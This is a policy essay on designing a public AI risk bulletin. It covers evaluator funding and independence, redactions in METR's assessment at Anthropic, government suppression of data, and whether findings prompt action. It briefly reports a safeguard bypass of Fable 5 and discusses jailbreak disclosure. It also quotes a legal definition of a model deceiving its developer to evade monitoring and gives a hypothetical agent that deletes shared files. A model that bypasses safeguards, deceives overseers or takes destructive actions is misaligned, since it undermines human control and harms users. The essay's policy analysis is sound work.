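AI risk ratings leave even more room for this, because METR's reviewers and Anthropic's staff can both write "low" without a shared definition. A publisher could test its consistency by giving two teams the same evidence for a few models in each issue and publishing how often they agree and which team tends to rate higher.

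### Could a fixed series measure the wrong danger?

A publisher that never changes its questions may build an excellent record of something that no longer matters. A bulletin designed in 2023 might have tracked whether chatbots explain how to make weapons, but not whether agents break into other organisations' computers.

METR's chart has drawn a similar criticism. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Faisal, the 80% time horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam's estimates based on METR's chart were about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Some of this gap may arise because Naam extrapolated METR's figures from scores on Epoch's index, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than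 most real work, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

However, if METR had replaced its old tasks with more realistic ones, nobody could tell whether AI was improving faster or slower than in 2025. A publisher that changes its questions whenever the main danger seems to change has the same difficulty comparing results over time, and readers may suspect it of choosing questions to get alarming or reassuring answers.

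The objection is a good reason to add questions, but not to replace them all at once. If a bulletin has ten questions and replaces no more than one a year, at least nine will have a figure from the year before. The bulletin can also add questions as soon as new dangers appear, marking them as having no history yet.

### What should stay fixed

The definition of each harm, the unit, the source used to settle forecasts and the rule for choosing which models to cover should change least. If "unauthorised action" means sending an email in one issue and deleting a database in the next, better testing won't make their scores comparable. Words such as "low" should also keep a fixed meaning, preferably with a range of probabilities attached.

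The tasks will have to change, because models learn them or become too capable for them. The publisher should keep most of them secret and replace a few at a time. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the publisher also needs two test setups. A standard setup that stays the same for years shows the trend, while the best setup available shows what the model can do now. A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should look at the results from the best setup.

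Published forecasts should never change, even when the publisher revises the data behind them. Suppose someone had forecast that GPT-5's time horizon would be above 180 minutes. That forecast would be wrong by METR's first estimate of 138 minutes but right by its January estimate of 214. The forecast needs a rule, written before the first result, for which estimate counts.

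## Who should pay for a bulletin, and who could suppress it?

Asking the same questions for years costs money, and the funder may not like the answers. A publisher also needs access to models and company data, and the freedom to print what it finds. It can be independent in one of these ways without being independent in the others. For example, an evaluator funded entirely by donations can still see only what a company chooses to show it, while another with full access might need permission to publish.

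The best evidence is about money, and it comes from outside AI.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false readings could lose its certification.

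*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the system still worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. For most plants, this was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

The economists and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

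1. Each plant had to use an auditor chosen for it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, and auditors knew that the chance of this was 20%.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

A 20% chance of a repeat visit may sound low, but it adds up. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and the agency picks visits independently, the chance that it will repeat at least one of the ten is

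1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

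Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. But Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the central pool would have achieved alone. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A bulletin that copied the pool but skipped the repeat tests might benefit much less.

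### Bond ratings after the issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers, so a change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

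The comparison can't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have changed in other ways in 1974. However, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change in S&P's methods wouldn't easily explain this. Duflo and colleagues also cite a later comparison of an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one, in which the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

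A public AI bulletin can't fund itself by charging readers, as credit rating agencies once did. One common explanation for why the agencies stopped charging investors is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying for them. A public bulletin is free to everyone from the start, so the money has to come from donors, governments or AI developers.

### Who pays AI evaluators now?

Anthropic and OpenAI are using more outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes many questions about the field's independence.

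METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it a lot of free tokens, the units they use to charge for their models. A company that disliked METR's findings couldn't cut off its income, but could make METR's work more expensive by no longer giving it free tokens.

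OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, one of Epoch's best-known benchmarks, and a contract prevented Epoch from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch kept some solutions back as a check.

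Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. Epoch also published a result that was less flattering to its funder. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, while OpenAI had announced more than 25% for an earlier version with more computing power. The secrecy was the larger failure, because readers who saw o3's first score had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had paid for the test.

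Commercial evaluators have customers to keep. Arena sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, and the consulting firm Accenture is now one of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. This gives Accenture a reason to want customers to trust Claude, and a rule against financial dependence doesn't address that incentive.

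Government institutes avoid this problem because taxpayers fund them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release.

| | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can hold back results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for unpublished evidence |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath | OpenAI | Nobody, once a model is public | Epoch AI |
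| Arena | Investors and customers, including developers | Developers, before release | Developers, for private tests |
| UK AISI | Taxpayers | Developers, before release | The government |

Of these four, METR probably has the fewest financial conflicts. Its latest work at Anthropic shows how far that gets an evaluator.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic didn't pay METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

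*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got better access than it had expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR's rough guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If those figures are right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

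The main published evidence for a speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic could conclude from these figures that the speed-up is modest.

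METR settled on a doubling partly because of evidence that it couldn't publish. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR doesn't seem to have simply confirmed what it already expected. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the results.

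### What readers couldn't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any unpublished information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors make faster progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was an improvement on METR's spring pilot, which companies could leave without the public finding out.

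The redacted evidence included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as anything that might stop AI from speeding up research further. A government would probably want this analysis most, because it helps show whether a doubling is likely to become a tripling. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have read it differently if they had been able to see it.

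Earlier redactions mattered less. The parts OpenAI had removed from METR's GPT-5 report in 2025 were details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of these cuts affected the conclusions. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its public review (METR, 2026). The difference may have more to do with the subject than with growing secrecy, since a rival would learn more from how a company speeds up its research than from how a model behaves in a test.

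Even so, readers of a public report can miss details that are in the private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and wrote that a factor above two was plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

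The public statement was defensible, but it would also have been true if the speed-up had been only 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A bulletin could avoid this by always printing the estimate and its range.

A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the full assessment, but Anthropic declined on 4 December 2026, citing commercially sensitive information. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that this could justify keeping the material from the public, but argued that it didn't justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company.

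### When is it reasonable to withhold evidence?

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, gives three reasons for publishing as much evidence as possible. Developers could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. Anyone could also judge whether the evaluator had done a good job.

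Rivals who read a published assessment may learn how to build more capable models as well as how to monitor them, and Anthropic says it wants to avoid a very similar harm. This is a serious objection to publishing, particularly for an assessment that found AI progress had become much faster. Anthropic also points out that some information could help malicious actors.

Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safety, such as how often a monitoring system misses a misbehaving agent, and weaker for the details of a training method. Plenty of evidence falls in between. The public can learn from a chart of research speed how quickly danger is growing, but rivals can also learn from it that Anthropic's methods work.

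The company currently decides these cases. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. He may be sincere, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

Anthropic announced wider access for METR on 15 October 2026, three weeks before the assessment came out. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. According to the report's headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. That protects METR's conclusions, but the November assessment shows that a company can still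 remove most of the support for an evaluator's conclusions without changing them.

Closer access can also make evaluators less impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may start to see its problems as the staff do. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic so far, finding in May that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but a bulletin would need evaluators to stay willing to criticise for years.

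### Public money has its own risks

A government could require access by law, and it doesn't need to keep AI companies as customers. But several American cases from 2025 and 2026 show how easily a government can interrupt or suppress its own information.

In January 2025, the new Trump administration told US health agencies to pause public communications. The CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* then missed two issues, its first gap in more than 60 years. The delayed articles included studies of bird flu. The pause kept doctors from seeing the studies on time, without any need to falsify data.

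On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported weak job growth and cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the numbers were rigged but gave no evidence. The bureau routinely revises its job figures, partly because some employers answer the survey late. An AI bulletin would also have to revise its incident counts as late reports came in, and a politician could present an honest correction as proof of incompetence or bias.

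An expiring contract can threaten a bulletin even when nobody is trying to suppress it. The CVE programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identification number, and the EPSS forecasts rely on these numbers. The US government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the programme, was due to lapse on 16 April 2025, and the government extended it for 11 months at the last moment. If the funding had stopped, EPSS could have struggled to cover new flaws even with its own staff and money intact.

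The clearest AI example is the US government's framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the framework is voluntary and that the order behind it asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. The government finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. But according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the government wouldn't say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

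*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that had read the government's framework were mainly large ones, and that the government had largely left out open-source developers. Groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for details (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September it received 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, judging by *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

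There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, but not the whole framework. A hospital learns nothing from hearing that a model passed unless it knows what the model had to do and what would have counted as failure.

### Trackers that closed

A publisher can also stop for good reasons. Hugging Face launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to run the same benchmarks on models that anyone could download. It switched to harder benchmarks in June 2024 and retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models. The team said the tests were becoming obsolete and might encourage developers to improve the wrong things.

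Papers with Code, a site owned by Meta that collected results from thousands of benchmarks, closed in July 2025. Copies of much of the old data survived, but readers had to look elsewhere for new results.

Closure would do more damage to a bulletin of forecasts, because its track record takes so long to build. In the earlier example with 20 correlated questions per quarterly issue, readers needed 19 issues to detect a threefold error. A three-year grant would pay for only 12, so the bulletin could run out of money before anyone knew whether its probabilities were accurate.

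### Safeguards

The Gujarat experiment suggests that developers can safely pay for a bulletin if they can't choose the evaluator or change the fee. Suppose, for illustration, that the bulletin costs $10 million a year. Five developers could each pay $2 million a year into a central pool, with the amounts fixed for five years. A developer that got a bad assessment would still owe $2 million the next year. Donations could cover the start-up costs and keep the bulletin going if a developer refused to pay.

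The body that runs the pool should assign the evaluators and rotate them. Random assignment would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations can do this work, but the developer shouldn't choose its own evaluator. A second team should repeat a random part of each assessment. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so repeating a fifth of it might take five or six person-weeks. This wouldn't be cheap, but without it, readers would have to trust one team's judgement of evidence they can't see.

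Every developer should agree to the same list of data and models before the assessment begins, and the bulletin should record any request a developer refuses. A developer could ask for redactions, but someone else, such as a small panel with technical and security expertise, should approve them. Each redaction should have a stated reason and an expiry date, since a training secret may be worth little to rivals after a year or two. Regulators and parliamentary committees could read the full version in confidence until the redactions expire.

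The bulletin should come out on its scheduled date even if evidence is missing, with "not provided" in place of each missing answer. Neither the developers nor a minister should be able to postpone it. A fixed term for the editor would help but wouldn't be enough, since Erika McEntarfer was fired as US commissioner of labor statistics during a four-year term. It would be safer for publishers in two countries to hold the same data, with each free to issue the bulletin if the other stops.

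The publisher should plan for its own closure while it still has money. It could keep a year's costs in reserve and name a successor. The successor would have to start a new series unless it received the secret test questions and the rules for settling open forecasts, as well as the public archive.

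## Do companies and governments act on published AI risk findings?

A bulletin with secure funding and an independent editor is still a waste of money if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's study of outside evaluations, published in November 2026, is useful evidence on whether anyone would. Its researchers reviewed 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded to the reports, and mostly found none.

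### How the Belfer study counted

A single report may contain several results about different models, so the researchers counted findings instead of reports and narrowed them down in steps:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
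| Significant findings without a specific, proportionate, documented company response | 154 |

The study's definition of a safety hazard comes from the developers' own published safety frameworks. This makes the result harder for developers to dismiss, since they had already said that these kinds of danger matter.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and say explicitly which finding had prompted it. Companies did this for only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

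The study's main limitation is that it can't count fixes that companies don't announce. Suppose an evaluator shows in March that a model will help with a cyberattack if the user asks in a certain way, and the developer quietly fixes this in April. The study would record no response. Companies sometimes have decent reasons to keep quiet, because announcing a fix may draw attackers to older models that still have the flaw. If, hypothetically, companies had silently fixed the problems described in 60 of the 154 findings, the share without a response would fall from 86% to 47%.

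The newest findings also had only about three months to attract a response before the study came out. On the other hand, a documented fix may not work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders renewed access, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a fix works.

The 86% is therefore a good measure of how much the public can find out, though a poor estimate of how many dangers remain. A hospital choosing an AI agent can't take an unannounced fix into account, even if it works perfectly.

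Companies haven't promised to do much better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the median framework a score of 18%, and estimates that one combining the best existing practice on every criterion would score only about 50%. Anthropic's framework commits the company to publish summaries of its evaluations and ask outside experts for input, but doesn't require anyone else to replicate the results.

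The Belfer Center's researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They want formal rules for how companies respond to findings and for checking the fixes. A modest version might resemble American transport safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the board sends it, and the board publishes whether it finds each reply acceptable. An AI bulletin could similarly list every serious finding with the developer's reply, or "no reply".

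### When the US government limited access

The US government has shown it can act on AI risk quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model. Three days later, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials the night before and shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal letter arrived that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

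The letter didn't explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models could find them without any bypass.

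Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but some security experts agreed with it. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

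The government argued that a weakness in Mythos's safeguards mattered more because Mythos was more capable than any other model. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of dismissing the problem as isolated when it could have paused access. The government's argument has some merit, because a narrow bypass does little harm itself but may be a sign that someone will find a broader one. Anthropic had said that someone probably would eventually. But the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge how likely a broader bypass was.

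On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable had been unavailable for 18 days.

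In a milder case, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI said the model didn't cross its own risk threshold, but acknowledged that it could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was officially voluntary, but the Fable order gave companies a strong reason to cooperate.

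### Did published findings drive these decisions?

Published findings had some influence. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was good at finding software flaws, and officials became increasingly concerned after that. But a private report from Amazon and several phone calls prompted the order itself. The report wouldn't have appeared in the Belfer Center's data because Amazon hadn't published it.

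More systematic evidence, however, suggested that Fable's safeguards were strong. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours testing them before the launch. It says they were much more effective than those of any earlier model, and that nobody had found a way to bypass them broadly. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had also told the government about the release date several times, and the government hadn't objected.

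Amazon's report may have had more effect because it concerned one named model, came from a company with access to senior officials, and gave them a simple choice about whether to keep that model available. A published report about a general trend in safeguards doesn't force anyone to make a quick decision. But reporting privately to officials is unfair to researchers without those contacts. Rich Barton-Cooper argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that people who find dangerous flaws in frontier models have nowhere safe to report them.

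A bulletin could make such decisions more predictable if its publisher stated in advance what evidence would justify a restriction. For instance, a narrow bypass might require the developer to reply within a week, while a bypass that worked across most kinds of cyberattack might justify suspending the model. Anthropic would still have disliked a suspension, but it could have argued about whether the evidence met the standard.

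Since June, the White House has moved towards more control over testing. In September, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers while it made sure US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, were informally answering to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Marcus found that the government's framework for evaluating models is also largely secret. The public may therefore see more decisions like the Fable order without seeing the findings behind them.

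### What makes disclosure work?

Governments have often tried to reduce risks by publishing information, with very mixed results. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared many such policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007), from nutrition labels to company accounts. They argue that disclosure works through an "action cycle". People have to use the information in decisions they already make, and the organisations it describes have to notice that those decisions have changed and find it worthwhile to improve.

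For AI, this means that a hospital has to see and understand a safety figure while it is choosing an agent, and have another agent to choose. The developer then has to notice that it is losing hospitals because of safety. If it thinks the reason is price, it will cut the price instead of making the agent safer.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before it released Llama 4. Developers evidently respond to public scores when they think customers care about them. However, a developer may improve its score more than its product.

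### The restaurant grades that may not have prevented illness

Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known success story for disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade near the entrance, with an A for scores of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, and a C for 70 to 79. The grade is easy for diners to act on because they see it just before they decide where to eat, and there is usually another restaurant nearby.

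Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the restaurant hygiene grades in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). After the grade cards appeared, inspection scores rose and restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Advocates of disclosure came to cite the study routinely.

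Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the last result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They collected more years of hospital data, along with records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The researchers found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

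This could produce a 20% fall. For example, if a county normally has 100 admissions a year and an outbreak raises the number to 125, a return to normal is a 20% drop, regardless of what restaurants post in their windows.

This challenge removes the best evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't refute the finding that customers paid attention to them. Higher inspection scores are weaker evidence, because an inspector who knows that an 89 will drive customers away may be tempted to award a 90.

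An AI bulletin could easily get undeserved credit in the same way. If one starts in January 2027, after a year with several serious agent incidents, its first year may be calmer just by chance. The publisher should decide beforehand what to compare. For example, it could publish ratings for a randomly chosen half of the hospital agents on the market and see whether their developers fix more problems than the other developers do.

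### The colour-coded terror alert

The United States introduced a national terror alert system in March 2002. Its five levels rose from green, for a low risk of attack, through blue, yellow and orange to red. The level never fell below yellow in the nine years before the government abandoned the system. People couldn't tell whether the danger had stayed that high or whether no official wanted to be responsible for lowering the level.

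The alert also failed at the first half of the action cycle. A family in Ohio usually couldn't learn from an orange alert what might happen, where, or what to do about it. The family couldn't use the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting, because it didn't know the chance of an attack, the cost of a useful precaution, or the loss that precaution would prevent.

The police did have a way to respond to alerts, but it was expensive. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in 2003 that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security during a high alert. Since the alert colours didn't correspond to probabilities, nobody could check whether the spending was worthwhile.

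In 2011, the government replaced the colours with a system designed to describe a specific threat, recommend steps and give each alert an end date. These are good rules for an AI bulletin too. An alert such as "Loss-of-control risk: orange" would have all the faults of the old system. An instruction such as "Until 31 March, don't let this version of the agent send payments without approval" would be much more useful, even to a reader who disagreed with it.

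### A list that comes with a deadline

The most direct way to make people act on a finding is to require them to. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this with its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the list Martinuz and Ceravolo used to test EPSS, the daily forecast of software attacks.

CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to deal with it. The terror alert did not meet the last condition. Each entry gives the required action, usually to install the maker's update, or to stop using the product if there is no remedy.

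The binding directive that created the catalogue in November 2021 normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten either deadline for a grave threat. Private companies had no duty to follow the list, though CISA urged them to.

Many seem to have used the list anyway. Bitsight, a company that measures organisations' security from outside, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. The list probably doesn't explain all of this gap, because flaws that attackers are already using tend to be serious and well publicised. The median for listed flaws was also still much longer than two weeks.

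The list is also short enough to act on. Only about one in 1,000 of the flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 sample were added to it within the period they checked. An agency told to fix every flaw in two weeks would be unable to fix most of them.

A similar AI list could cover failures that have happened outside tests and have a known fix. Suppose three offices report that the same agent deletes shared files when it runs out of storage, and the developer confirms that switching off one permission prevents this. The government could require its own departments to switch off that permission within two weeks, and other offices could do the same. The list wouldn't help with dangers that nobody has seen yet or that nobody knows how to fix, so forecasts and evaluations would still be needed for those.

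A compulsory deadline is also the same for every user, so a department that keeps three backups would have to change the permission as quickly as one with none. That is reasonable for a precaution that takes ten minutes, but not for one that shuts down a hospital's pharmacy system.

### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, creates some of the information flow a bulletin would need. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

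A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

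These regular summaries are the closest thing in the law to a risk bulletin, but they go to the state, not the public. The law also doesn't specify which questions they must answer, so officials may struggle to compare summaries from two companies, or one company's summaries from spring and autumn.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds:

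1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

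The resulting figures would leave out a lot. If an AI agent orders the wrong dose and a patient dies, the hospital might call that a serious incident, but it isn't obviously a loss of control. Lawyers could also argue about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. It apparently injured nobody and began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so it would have to fit the fourth definition.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. A hospital could learn that the state reviewed, say, 12 incidents, but not whether any involved the AI agent the hospital uses. Without figures on how much AI agents are used, it also won't know whether 12 incidents amount to a high rate.

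In the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, including Ziosi, defend its basic approach, which they call "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and provide evidence. Government bodies then check their claims. The approach is meant to help with a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait.

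The Carnegie report finds that the "verify" half is unfinished. California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and check companies' assessments, and it must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It also needs a plan for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing better AI. The existing rules leave important choices open, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials should sort urgent reports from minor ones. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, so a good reporting format in California could spread to other states.

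The penalties are also modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue that brings a company under these rules. A developer that cares about its reputation will probably comply anyway, but the fine won't be much of a deterrent to one that expects a report to cost it a $50 million contract.

### Who has an affordable action?

Legal duties would matter less if readers already had good reasons to act. The cost-loss rule shows how much those reasons vary among a bulletin's four main readers. The figures in the table are invented, and each threshold applies to the event that the reader is trying to avoid.

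| Reader and precaution | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: hire a second pharmacist | $150,000 | $1.2 million | 12.5% |
| Hospital: use the agent only for low-risk drugs | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |
| Insurer: turn down a policy | $130,000 in lost premium | $5 million | 2.6% |
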